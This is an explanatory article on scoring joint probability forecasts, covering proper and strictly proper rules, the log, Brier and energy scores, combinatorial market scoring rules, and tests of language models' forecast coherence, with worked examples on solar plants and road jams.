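# Scoring joint probability forecasts, and what happens when the forecaster can influence the outcomes

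## What a joint forecast is and how it is scored

A probabilistic forecast states how likely each possible outcome of a future event is. Weather services, flood agencies, epidemiologists and grid operators issue such forecasts, and online tournaments collect them from the public. A scoring rule grades a forecast by computing a penalty from the forecast and the observed outcome, so lower scores are better. (Some papers use rewards instead, which only flips the sign.) Scoring rules originated in meteorology, where Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a formula that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Economists have since used the same formulas to get people to state what they believe. A joint forecast gives probabilities for several quantities together, since a separate probability for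 each may leave out what the user most needs.

### Why separate probabilities are not enough

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, take an example from electricity. The manager of a network of solar plants must decide, a day ahead, which plants to shut down for maintenance and how much electricity to promise for every hour of the next day. Only a limited number of plants may run. Each promised unit earns 1, and each unit that the running plants then fail to deliver costs a fine of λ, which is greater than 1. So the manager chooses the plants, and a promise s for each hour, to maximise the expected value of

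s − λ · max(0, s − total output of the running plants),

added up over the hours. A forecast of average output will not do, because a shortfall costs money and a surplus earns none. A perfect probability distribution for each plant will not do either, and a small case with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the manager may run two of three plants for a single hour. Each plant produces 10 units under a clear sky and nothing under cloud, and each has an even chance of a clear sky. Plants A and B are in the same valley and always have the same weather. Plant C is far away and has independent weather. The fine is 3 per missing unit. If the manager runs A and C and promises 10 units, she falls short only when both are under cloud, which happens a quarter of the time, so she earns 10 − 3 × 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 on average. No other promise does better. If she runs A and B, both are under cloud half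 the time, so the same promise earns 10 − 3 × 10 × 1/2 = −5 on average, and she does best to promise nothing.

If her forecast is exactly right about each plant on its own but treats the three as independent, the two pairs look equally good. She may well run A and B and promise 10, expecting an average gain of 2.5 but losing 5 on average. Marcotte and colleagues warn that a manager whose forecast misses the association between stations may make this mistake by activating stations in only one area, which leaves the whole day's production dependent on local weather.

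Three terms describe what went wrong. The *joint distribution* is the set of probabilities of every combination of the outcomes. A *marginal* is the probability distribution of one outcome taken alone. *Dependence* is whatever the joint distribution contains beyond its marginals. The two pairs of plants have identical marginals and differ in nothing but dependence:

| Pair | Both clear | Only the first clear | Only the second clear | Neither clear |
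|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A and C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If two yes-or-no events have marginal probabilities a and b, a joint forecast needs only one more number, the probability c that both happen. The probabilities of both events, only the first, only the second and neither are c, a − c, b − c and 1 − a − b + c, respectively. The events are independent when c = ab, and the difference c − ab is their covariance. Ten yes-or-no events, by contrast, have 1,024 possible combinations and so 1,023 free probabilities. The marginals account for ten of these and the correlations between pairs for another 45.

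The rest is dependence that pairwise correlations don't capture. For example, the three events could be that one fair coin lands heads, that a second, independent coin lands heads, and that the two coins match. Every pair of these events is independent, so every correlation is zero, but knowing whether any two of them happened determines whether the third did.

How much of a joint forecast a user needs depends on the decision. The solar manager's total payoff is the sum of her hourly payoffs, so she needs to know how the plants' outputs vary together within each hour. The link between one hour and the next makes no difference to her, though it would if she had a battery.

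### Proper and strictly proper rules

Write S(p, y) for the penalty when the forecaster reports the distribution p and the outcome y occurs, and S(p, q) for the average penalty of that report when outcomes follow the distribution q. A scoring rule is *proper* if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q,

so that no report has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that every other report does worse. From the forecaster's side q is whatever she believes. A strictly proper rule gives her a reason to report that belief, provided that she cares about her expected penalty and nothing else; it does not make the belief accurate.

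Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that Claude Shannon had placed the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*.

Plausible scoring formulas can fail the test. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a forecaster reports a probability p, which can be penalised in three ways. Under the linear rule, the penalty is 1 minus the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. Under the zero-one rule, it is 1 if the outcome she called more likely does not occur, and 0 otherwise. Under the Brier score, it is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

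| Reported probability | Linear rule | Zero-one rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the linear rule, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty, so the rule is improper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that the version of this rule for continuous quantities is also improper, despite its intuitive appeal, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became the field's standard reference after its journal publication in 2007. The zero-one rule is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report of 0.7 gets the best expected score but an exaggerated one does equally well. Under the Brier score, 0.7 is the only report with the best expected score.

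The difference between proper and strictly proper rules matters a great deal for joint forecasts. Adding up separate Brier scores for each solar plant gives a proper rule, since no forecaster can expect to do better than by reporting the true marginals, but the rule is not strictly proper. A forecaster who knows that plants A and B share their weather and one who believes they are independent both report one half for each plant, so both receive 0.25 per plant whatever the outcome. The false forecast of independence, which ruins the manager, therefore gets the same score as the true forecast, no matter how much data is collected.

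### Proper for which distributions?

Gneiting and Raftery define a rule as proper *relative to* a class of distributions if the inequality holds whenever both the report and the truth belong to that class. One reason to specify a class is that the penalty must be defined for the distributions in it. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the observed value, so it requires a forecast with a density. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018), the guide to a widely used software package, therefore describes the score as strictly proper for distributions with densities.

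This limit affected a 2005 forecasting competition, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the competition applied the logarithmic score to densities on the real line, although the observations took only discrete values. Entrants could therefore improve their scores by assigning artificially high density to those values. The true distribution had no density and lay outside the class, so the guarantee of strict propriety did not cover it.

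Whether a scoring rule is strictly proper or only proper can also depend on the class of distributions. The continuous ranked probability score, a common rule for a single numerical quantity, is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value, integrated over all thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery state that it is proper for all distributions on the real line but strictly proper only for those with a finite mean. If the true distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no finite mean, every report, including the honest one, has an infinite expected penalty, so all reports tie.

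Whether a score for joint forecasts is strictly proper also depends on which distributions are allowed. The sum of separate Brier scores is strictly proper if the plants' outcomes are independent under every allowed distribution, because the marginals then determine the joint distribution. If dependence is allowed, the sum is still proper but not strictly proper.

Independent forecasts also do not form a *convex* class, one that contains every mixture of its members, and both reviews work with convex classes. A forecast that both valley plants will certainly have clear sky makes them independent in the technical sense, and so does a forecast that both will certainly have cloud. An equal mixture of the two is the distribution of A and B in the table of pairs, which has the strongest possible dependence. A forecaster who is unsure which weather system will arrive therefore needs a class that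 includes dependent forecasts.

### The representation theorem

One theorem describes all proper scoring rules at once. McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it for finite lists of outcomes; Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, extended McCarthy's result to probability densities with the tools of convex analysis, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it for general outcome spaces. For a finite list, with the sign turned from reward to penalty, it states that a scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a concave function H of the reported distribution such that the penalty for outcome j is

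S(p, j) = H(p) + ⟨h(p), e_j − p⟩,

and strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave. Here e_j is the forecast that gives outcome j probability 1, h(p) is the slope of H at p, and the angle brackets mean "multiply component by component and add". Concave means that H at a mixture of two distributions is at least the corresponding average of its two values; strictly concave means that it is always more. Where H has a kink, h(p) may be the slope of any plane that touches H at p and nowhere passes below it. The theorem also has a regularity condition, which permits an infinite penalty only for an outcome that the forecaster called impossible.

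For a single event, the formula can be pictured by graphing H as an arch over the probabilities from 0 to 1. A forecaster who reports p selects the line tangent to the arch at p. The line's height at 1 is her penalty if the event happens, its height at 0 is her penalty if it does not, and its height at q is her expected penalty when the true probability is q. Because H is concave, it never rises above its tangents, so her expected penalty is at least H(q) whatever she reports, and it equals H(q) if she reports q.

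Conversely, suppose the rule is proper. For any fixed report, the expected penalty is a straight line in q. At each q, the lowest of these lines has the value H(q) = S(q, q), so H is concave, because the minimum of a family of straight lines is always concave. The line for each report touches H at that report, so it is a tangent.

For the Brier score, the arch is H(p) = p(1 − p), with slope 1 − 2p. At a report of 0.9, its height is 0.09 and its slope is −0.8. The tangent at that point has height 0.01 at q = 1, which is (0.9 − 1)², and height 0.81 at q = 0, which is 0.9². At q = 0.7 the tangent's height is 0.25, as in the table of rules.

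The zero-one rule fails because its H is a tent with straight sides. The line that touches H at 0.9 runs along the whole side and also touches it at 0.7, which produces the ties. Under the linear rule, the expected penalty for an honest forecast is 2q(1 − q), which is strictly concave, but the rule fails because its penalty lines are not tangent to that curve and cross below it. A concave H is therefore not enough, and the penalty lines must also be its tangents.

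The theorem also applies when the outcomes are combinations of events, such as the four sky combinations of two plants or the 1,024 combinations of ten events. Any bounded, strictly concave function of those probabilities yields a strictly proper rule for the joint distribution, so there are many such rules. The theorem also explains why scoring the plants one by one is not strictly proper for the joint distribution. If both marginals are held at one half while c, the probability that both skies are clear, runs from 0 to 1/2, the H of the summed Brier scores stays at 1/2. This H is concave but not strictly concave, and a rule distinguishes between joint distributions with the same marginals only if its H curves as the dependence changes.

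### Entropy, divergence and what the forecaster cannot change

H is called the *entropy* of the rule. It is the expected penalty of an honest report, and so a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is under that rule. The *divergence* D(p, q) is the extra expected penalty for reporting p when the truth is q, which in the picture is the gap at q between the tangent and the arch:

D(p, q) = H(p) + ⟨h(p), q − p⟩ − H(q).

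Since the tangent's height at q is the expected penalty, moving H(q) to the other side gives

expected penalty = H(truth) + D(report, truth).

The Brier score on one event confirms this in a few lines. The event happens with probability q, at a penalty of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, at a penalty of p². The average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

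With q at 0.7 the entropy is 0.21, and a report of 0.9 adds 0.04. (Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared errors over both "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every figure but doesn't change the best report.) The Brier divergence is symmetric, whereas under most rules overstating and understating by the same amount add different amounts. Savage showed that for a single event a symmetric divergence can only be a multiple of (p − q)².

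A forecaster with a low average penalty may be skilled or may have had easy events to predict, so Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same situations. Meteorologists often try to correct for difficulty with a *skill score*, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this ratio is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

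Two strictly proper rules can rank two flawed forecasts differently, even on the same events, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that unlimited data will not remove the difference. The rules are only guaranteed to both rank the true distribution first, so choosing a rule means choosing which errors matter.

The split also shows why the forecaster does best to report honestly. Her report p does not affect the entropy H(q), so she can only reduce the divergence, which reaches zero when she reports q. This reasoning assumes that q stays fixed while she chooses p, a condition McCarthy stated in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote it as his fourth assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the predicted event. Most later work makes the same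 assumption without stating it. If the forecaster can influence the event, she can also lower H(q). For example, if someone scored the solar manager's own forecasts, she could lower H(q) by shutting down a plant whose output she finds hard to predict.

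## The logarithmic and quadratic scores on a whole joint distribution

Suppose a traffic office forecasts whether each of two roads into a city will be jammed tomorrow morning. Event X is a jam on the north road and Y is a jam on the south road. Each has a probability of 1/2, but bad weather slows both roads, so usually either both jam or neither does. The true joint distribution gives 0.45 to jams on both roads, 0.45 to no jam on either, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. The covariance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, and the correlation is 0.8. One forecaster reports this distribution. Another has the same marginals but believes the roads are independent, so she gives 0.25 to each of the four cases.

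As with the solar plants, the separate Brier scores sum to 0.50 every morning for both forecasters. The separate log scores also have the same sum for both, 1.386, so neither sum is strictly proper for the joint distribution.

Many evaluations use such sums anyway. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, describe equal weights for all the marginals as a common default and give the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition as an example. They also state that the sum is strictly proper whenever its parts are. This holds only for the marginals and not for the joint distribution, because, as they note, such scores cannot identify the correlation structure.

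### Scoring the four cases together

The office can score the joint forecast by treating the four cases as the possible outcomes of a single event. The joint log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the case that occurs. The joint Brier score is the sum of the squared errors in the four probabilities, measured from 1 for the case that occurs and from 0 for the other three.

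| Report | Log: both or neither | Log: only one jam | Log: expected | Brier: both or neither | Brier: only one jam | Brier: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.799 | 2.996 | 1.018 | 0.51 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Independence | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On the one morning in ten when only one road has a jam, the true forecast gets the worse score under both rules. Averaged over all mornings, it scores better by 0.368 under the log score and by 0.16 under the Brier score.

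Both joint rules are strictly proper, and the proofs are short. Write p_k for the reported probability of case k and q_k for its true probability. If case k occurs, the Brier penalty is Σ p_j² − 2p_k + 1, where the sum runs over all the cases. Averaging over the cases with their true probabilities gives

Σ p_j² − 2 Σ p_j q_j + 1 = Σ (p_j − q_j)² + 1 − Σ q_j².

The last two terms don't depend on the report. The first term is zero if the report matches the truth in every case and positive otherwise.

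The divergence of the log score, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of q_k ln(q_k/p_k) over the cases that can occur. The proof uses the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p_k/q_k, multiplying by q_k and adding up gives

Σ q_k ln(q_k/p_k) ≥ Σ (q_k − p_k) = 1 − Σ p_k ≥ 0,

where all the sums run over the cases that can occur. The two sides are equal only if p_k = q_k in every one of them, which leaves no probability for the rest. Neither proof depends on the number of cases, so both rules are strictly proper for any number of yes-or-no events.

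For both rules, the entropy in the representation theorem curves as the dependence changes, unlike that of the summed marginal scores. If both marginals stay at 1/2 while the probability of two jams rises from 0.25 to 0.45 to 0.50, the entropy of the joint log score falls from 1.386 to 1.018 to 0.693, and that of the joint Brier score falls from 0.75 to 0.59 to 0.50.

The log penalty on a joint forecast depends only on the probability given to the case that occurred, whereas the Brier penalty also depends on how the forecaster distributed the rest. Suppose both roads have jams, and two forecasters each gave that case 0.45. The first put most of the remainder on "neither", as the true distribution does, and the second spread it evenly over the other three cases. Both get a log penalty of 0.799, but the Brier penalty is 0.51 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

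Neither formula accounts for how far apart outcomes are. When both roads have jams, a forecast of exactly one jam is closer than a forecast of none, but both rules treat the two errors alike.

### Answering linked questions one at a time

The probability that both events happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

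−ln P(X and Y) = −ln P(X) − ln P(Y given X).

Likewise, the joint log penalty for d events is the sum of the penalties for each event given the outcomes of the events before it. Computing the total requires only the log score of each conditional forecast, and the total is the same whatever order the events are taken in.

The office can therefore ask three questions instead of requesting a table. How likely is a jam on the north road? How likely is a jam on the south road if the north road has one? How likely is a jam on the south road if the north road doesn't have one? The true answers are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Each morning the office scores the first answer and whichever of the other two applies. A forecaster who gives the true answers has an expected penalty of 0.693 on the first question and 0.325 on the conditional one, for a total of 1.018. The forecaster who believes in independence answers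 0.5 to all three and has an expected penalty of 0.693 on each of the two scored answers. Her total is 0.368 higher, and the whole difference comes from the conditional questions.

Different people can also answer different questions. Someone who knows only how trouble on the north road affects the south road can answer the two conditional questions and leave the weather to a colleague. She scores zero on the question whose condition fails and gets an ordinary log score on the one whose condition holds, so she does best by answering both honestly, provided each condition has some chance of coming true.

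A chain of Brier scores also gives the two forecasters different totals, 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 for the true report and 0.50 for the report that assumes independence. But the chain is a different rule from the joint Brier score, and its total can depend on the order of the questions.

However, the questions must form a chain. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that if a model predicts each word from the words before it, its conditional probabilities determine a unique joint distribution, while a set of conditionals that each depend on all the other words may not fit any joint distribution. For example, suppose a forecaster says that a jam on the north road raises the chance of one on the south road from 0.1 to 0.9, but that a jam on the south road doesn't change the chance of one on the north road. No table of four probabilities fits both answers.

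### Continuous quantities

The log score extends directly to several numerical quantities, such as the delay in minutes on each road. The forecaster reports a joint probability density f, and the penalty is −ln f(y), where y is the observed vector. (Ziel and Berk print the formula without the minus sign, although they treat lower scores as better.) The proof of strict properness carries over with integrals in place of sums, and so does the chain of conditional forecasts.

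Suppose the two delays, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The expected penalty is 2.327 for the true forecast and 2.838 for a forecast that treats the delays as independent. The difference is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.511. These penalties can be negative because a density can exceed 1. Changing the units shifts every forecaster's penalty by the same amount, so the differences between forecasters stay the same.

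A joint distribution may have no density even if all its marginals do. This happens whenever an exact relation links the quantities, as when the office forecasts the delay on each road and the total of the two. The possible outcomes then lie on a plane in three-dimensional space, so the density is undefined. The remedy is to drop the total and score only the two delays, which determine it.

A more common difficulty is that the forecast consists of a finite set of simulated scenarios. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, gives this as the reason the log score is hard to use on joint forecasts in practice. An evaluator can estimate a density by placing a small smooth bump around each scenario and adding up the bumps. But Jordan and colleagues warn that if the outcome falls in the tails of the simulated forecast, the penalty may depend heavily on the chosen width of the bumps. When the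 scenarios come from a model with known formulas, they recommend instead averaging the exact densities for the parameter values drawn in the simulation. Ziel and Berk add that density approximations become less efficient as the number of quantities grows.

### Impossible outcomes and very large tables

If a forecaster gives a case zero probability and it occurs, her log penalty is infinite, and no later success can bring her average down. The joint Brier penalty never exceeds 2. The infinite penalty is justified in that the outcome has refuted the forecast, but a forecaster can easily incur it on a joint distribution. A combination of events is rarer than any of its parts, and a forecaster who relies on past frequencies may give zero probability to a combination she has never seen.

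*Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) deals with this in sport, where it forecasts whether three statistics from a game will all reach given thresholds. With as few as 20 past games, the observed frequency is sometimes exactly zero or one. The paper therefore replaces k successes in n games with (k + 1)/(n + 2), which turns 0 out of 20 into 1/22 and caps the penalty at 3.09 if the event then occurs. This greatly improved the log score of the forecast from past frequencies. However, the paper scores only the probability that all three thresholds are met. That rule is strictly proper for this probability, but it does not assess how a forecaster divides the rest among the other seven combinations.

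A table of joint probabilities for d events has 2^d cells, or more than a billion for 30 events. The log score depends only on the probability of the cell that occurred, so an evaluator can score a forecast given as a chain of conditionals without writing out the table. The joint Brier score also depends on the sum of all the squared probabilities, which can be hard to compute.

The Brier score also changes in scale as the table grows. With five independent pairs of roads, each like the pair above, the log score's penalty for treating all ten roads as independent is 1.84, five times as large as before. The joint Brier score's penalty falls from 0.16 to 0.011 because all the probabilities are now tiny. The Brier score also varies less from one morning to the next, so the smaller penalty may not be proportionally harder to detect. But Brier scores from tables of different sizes can't be compared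 directly.

### Markets in combinations of events

A scoring rule produces one forecast from each person, so a sponsor who wants a single forecast must merge them. Averaging can distort the dependence between variables, because averaging forecasts that each treat the variables as independent usually produces one that treats them as dependent. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed a *market scoring rule*, in which people take turns revising one shared joint distribution. Each person receives b times the difference between the previous report's penalty and her own, where b is a stake the sponsor chooses. She cannot change the previous report, so her incentive to be honest is the same as under the ordinary rule.

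If the market starts at 0.25 for each case and uses the log score with b = 1, a trader who moves it to the true distribution gains 0.588 if both roads or neither road has a jam, and loses 1.609 if only one does. Her expected gain is 0.368, which is the divergence between the two reports. When many people trade, each payment cancels most of the one before, so the sponsor pays only the difference in score between the first report and the last.

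The sponsor's expected loss is greatest when the final report always identifies the correct case with certainty. It then equals b times the entropy of the starting distribution. From a uniform start on the two roads, this is 1.386b, the same as for two separate markets. If the sponsor knows about the dependence and starts at the true distribution, the expected loss is at most 1.018b in the joint market but still up to 1.386b in separate markets. Hanson concludes that, leaving aside computation, a market in all the combinations costs no more to fund than separate markets in the individual variables.

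Another advantage of the log score is that a trader can change a conditional forecast without changing the probability of the condition. Suppose she thinks only that the market has the wrong probability of Y given X, so she makes a bet that neither gains nor loses money if X doesn't happen. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, states that only log versions leave the probability of X unchanged. In a market that starts at 0.25 for each of the four combinations of X and Y, a bet that raises the probability of Y given X to 0.9 leaves the probability of X at 0.50 under the log rule. Under the joint Brier rule, a bet with the same aim lowers the probability of X to about 0.44, even though the trader has expressed no view on it.

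Computing prices is much harder than funding the market. Hanson estimated that the computers of 2003 could store the whole table for at most about thirty yes-or-no variables. A sponsor can instead store a sparse network in which each event depends directly on only a few others, but computing exact prices is still infeasible for most such networks. If the sponsor uses approximate prices, traders may find patterns in the errors and profit at the sponsor's expense. Hanson proposed running several smaller markets with overlapping variables and computing the prices in each one exactly. Traders could still profit from inconsistencies between the markets, but the sponsor's total loss would stay bounded.

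Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) simplify the distribution itself in *ParlayMarket*. They keep one parameter for each event and one for each pair, so 30 events need 465 parameters. They show that, with repeated trading, prices converge to the best approximation of the true distribution that uses only pairwise links, and that the expected loss grows no faster than the square of the number of events. They contrast this with losses that grow exponentially, which fits a sponsor who funds a separate market for every combination. The comparison does not fit Hanson's single log market, where the computation grows exponentially but the maximum loss from a uniform start is b × d × ln 2 for d events.

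Because of this simplification, the market misses any dependence beyond pairs. In the earlier example of two coins and whether they match, it would price all three events occurring together at 1/8, when the true probability is 1/4.

Commercial exchanges already sell many contracts on combinations of events, known as parlays, without a shared joint distribution. On the US exchange Kalshi, professional dealers quote a price for each combination on request. Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* (2026) reports that parlays grew from under 3% of the exchange's volume in September 2025 to about 22% in April 2026. Rana and colleagues compared Kalshi markets of similar size and found that the average gap between buying and selling prices was 11.9 cents for combinations and 5.1 cents for single events. Some quotes implied that two events together were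 more probable than one of them alone, which no joint distribution allows.

### Language models and joint forecasts

Most tests of language models as forecasters score one question at a time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the Brier score on separate yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains models on single questions of the same kind, so both measure only marginals. A benchmark could also score the joint distribution by adding conjunctions. For two events, the Brier scores for X, for Y and for "both" add up to a strictly proper rule for the joint distribution, because those three probabilities determine the whole joint table. In the roads example, the expected total is 0.7475 for reporting the true distribution and 0.7875 for reporting independence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) mentions a benchmark for language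 models that includes automatically generated conjunctions, but focuses on the version with human results for comparison.

Dependence can also distort a contest that scores only marginals. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with coin flips that share a hidden cause. Either every coin lands heads with probability 2/3 or every coin does so with probability 1/3, and the two cases are equally likely. An honest forecaster says 1/2 for every coin and expects a log penalty of 0.693 per flip. A gambler who says 2/3 for every coin expects a penalty of 0.752, but averages 0.637 if the true probability is 2/3. A second gambler who says 1/3 does equally well in the other case, so over many flips one of the two almost certainly beats the honest forecaster.

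Scoring the joint distribution would nearly close this gap. An honest joint forecast is an equal mixture of the two worlds, so it gives every sequence at least half the probability that the lucky gambler gives it. Its total penalty therefore exceeds the gambler's by at most ln 2, or about 0.693, whereas the honest marginal forecaster's penalty exceeds it by about 57 after a thousand flips. The lucky gambler still finishes first over a long run, because a prize for the lowest score rewards something other than a low expected penalty.

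A model's answers must fit some joint distribution before anyone can score them as a joint forecast. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a test based on the chain rule. It compares a model's probability for three events together with the product of its probabilities for the first event, the second given the first, and the third given both. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a more comprehensive test, which treats the stated probabilities as betting prices and computes the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee. This profit is zero exactly when some joint distribution fits all the answers. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, which guarantees a profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

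They asked fifteen models about 100 combinations of stock and date, usually with one question per session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points for its answers to be coherent. The models' Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

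Joint questions increased incoherence. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding the sixteen joint outcomes of two stocks to the questions about each stock raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average profit on the single-stock questions. Part of this rise could come from asking more questions, since each one is another chance for a contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with equal numbers of questions, and the sets with closer logical links still produced more incoherence.

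Coherence is a weaker requirement than accuracy. The forecaster who gives 0.25 to each of the four cases on the two roads is coherent, and only a joint score can reveal her mistake. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions about a stock's next-day return in one prompt. Those questions concerned one stock on one day, so we don't yet know whether the same approach works for joint outcomes.

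## The energy score and forecasts given as sets of scenarios

A weather service runs its model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and publishes the results. Each run is a complete scenario, and the set of runs is an *ensemble*. Gneiting and Raftery introduced the *energy score*, which accounts for how far each scenario lies from what happened. Unlike the log score, it doesn't need a density. Ziel and Berk describe it as probably the most widely used score for joint forecasts.

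For a forecast P and an outcome y, the penalty is

E‖X − y‖^b − ½ E‖X − X′‖^b,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from P, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The exponent b is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 2, usually 1.

The first term is the average distance from the forecast's scenarios to the outcome. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is half the average distance between two scenarios, so it rewards spread. Without it, a forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. In the two-road example, if 1 stands for a jam and 0 for no jam, outcomes that differ on one road are 1 apart and outcomes that differ on both are √2 apart. The first term averages 0.760 for a forecaster who reports the true distribution, but only 0.736 for one who always claims that both roads will jam. The second term is 0.380 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the other,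 so their average penalties are 0.380 and 0.736.

| Report | Both or neither | Only one jam | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.356 | 0.591 | 0.380 |
| Independence | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |

The energy score gives a smaller penalty to near misses than to wide ones. If both roads jam, a forecaster who was certain that only the north road would jam gets a penalty of 1, and one who was certain that neither would gets 1.414. The penalty also stays finite when the forecaster gave the outcome zero probability. If only one road jams, an ensemble with five scenarios of "both" and five of "neither" gets an energy penalty of 0.646, while its log penalty would be infinite.

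The energy score is based on distances, so it depends on the units of each quantity. If the office forecasts a delay in minutes and a queue in metres, the queue will account for most of the distance, so the office has to rescale the quantities first.

### Why only the true distribution gets the best expected score

Let Y and Y′ be independent draws from the true distribution Q. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^b, so the entropy of the rule is half the average distance between two outcomes. The divergence is

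D(P, Q) = E‖X − Y‖^b − ½ E‖X − X′‖^b − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^b.

This is half the *energy distance* between P and Q, as Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) note in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*. We still have to show that D is positive whenever P and Q differ.

The simplest case is a single quantity with b = 1. The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. If F and G are the cumulative distribution functions of P and Q, the probability that a threshold t separates X from Y is F(t)(1 − G(t)) + G(t)(1 − F(t)), and E|X − Y| is the integral of this over t. Treating the other two terms in the same way and subtracting leaves

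D(P, Q) = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt,

which is zero only if F and G are the same. When Q puts all its probability on the observed value, this integral is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is therefore the energy score for one quantity. For one yes-or-no event, it equals the Brier score.

For several quantities, the proof projects vectors onto lines. A vector's length is proportional to the average length of its projection onto a line, taken over all directions. The energy score is therefore proportional to the average CRPS of the projections, each of which is a weighted combination of the quantities. If D is zero, every weighted combination has the same distribution under P and Q, so P and Q are equal by the Cramér-Wold theorem.

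Two of these directions are the north road alone and the south road alone, and the forecast of independence is exactly right for both. Another is the number of jams. The true probabilities of zero, one and two jams are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, but the forecast of independence gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The whole gap of 0.047 between the two reports comes from directions that combine the roads.

For other values of b, the proof uses waves instead of shadows. For d quantities and any b strictly between 0 and 2,

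‖z‖^b = C ∫ (1 − cos⟨s, z⟩) / ‖s‖^(d+b) ds,

where C is a positive constant. Inserting this into the divergence gives

D(P, Q) = ½ C ∫ |φ_P(s) − φ_Q(s)|² / ‖s‖^(d+b) ds.

Here φ_P is the characteristic function of P, the average of e^(i⟨s, X⟩). Two distributions with the same characteristic function are equal, so D is again zero only for the true report.

The proof also requires the average of ‖X‖^b to be finite for both distributions. With b = 1, both must have a finite mean. Ziel and Berk repeat Székely and Rizzo's advice to choose a small b for heavy-tailed data. For example, the Cauchy distribution has no mean, but b = ½ works.

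The formula for ‖z‖^b does not hold at b = 2 because the integral diverges near s = 0. The first term of the score is then the squared distance from the forecast's mean to the outcome plus the forecast's total variance, and the second term subtracts that variance, leaving only the squared error of the mean. Both reports on the roads have a mean of one half for each road, so both get 0.50 every morning, as they do under the summed Brier scores.

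When the exponent b is above 2, the rule is not proper. Suppose b = 3 and a quantity is certain to be 0. The honest report gets a penalty of 0, but a report that gives even odds to −1 and 1 gets a lower penalty. Its first term is 1 and its credit is ½ × ½ × 2³ = 2, so its penalty is −1.

### Kernel scores

The same construction works with other measures of how different two outcomes are. Allen and colleagues write ρ(x, x′) for such a measure, called a kernel, and define the *kernel score* as

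E ρ(X, y) − ½ E ρ(X, X′) − ½ ρ(y, y).

The last term is zero whenever an outcome is at distance zero from itself. If the possible outcomes form a finite list, the divergence is

D(p, q) = −½ Σ (p_i − q_i)(p_j − q_j) ρ(x_i, x_j),

summed over all pairs i and j. The differences p_i − q_i always add up to zero. The score is therefore proper if Σ c_i c_j ρ(x_i, x_j) is never positive for coefficients c that add up to zero. Mathematicians call a kernel with this property *conditionally negative definite*.

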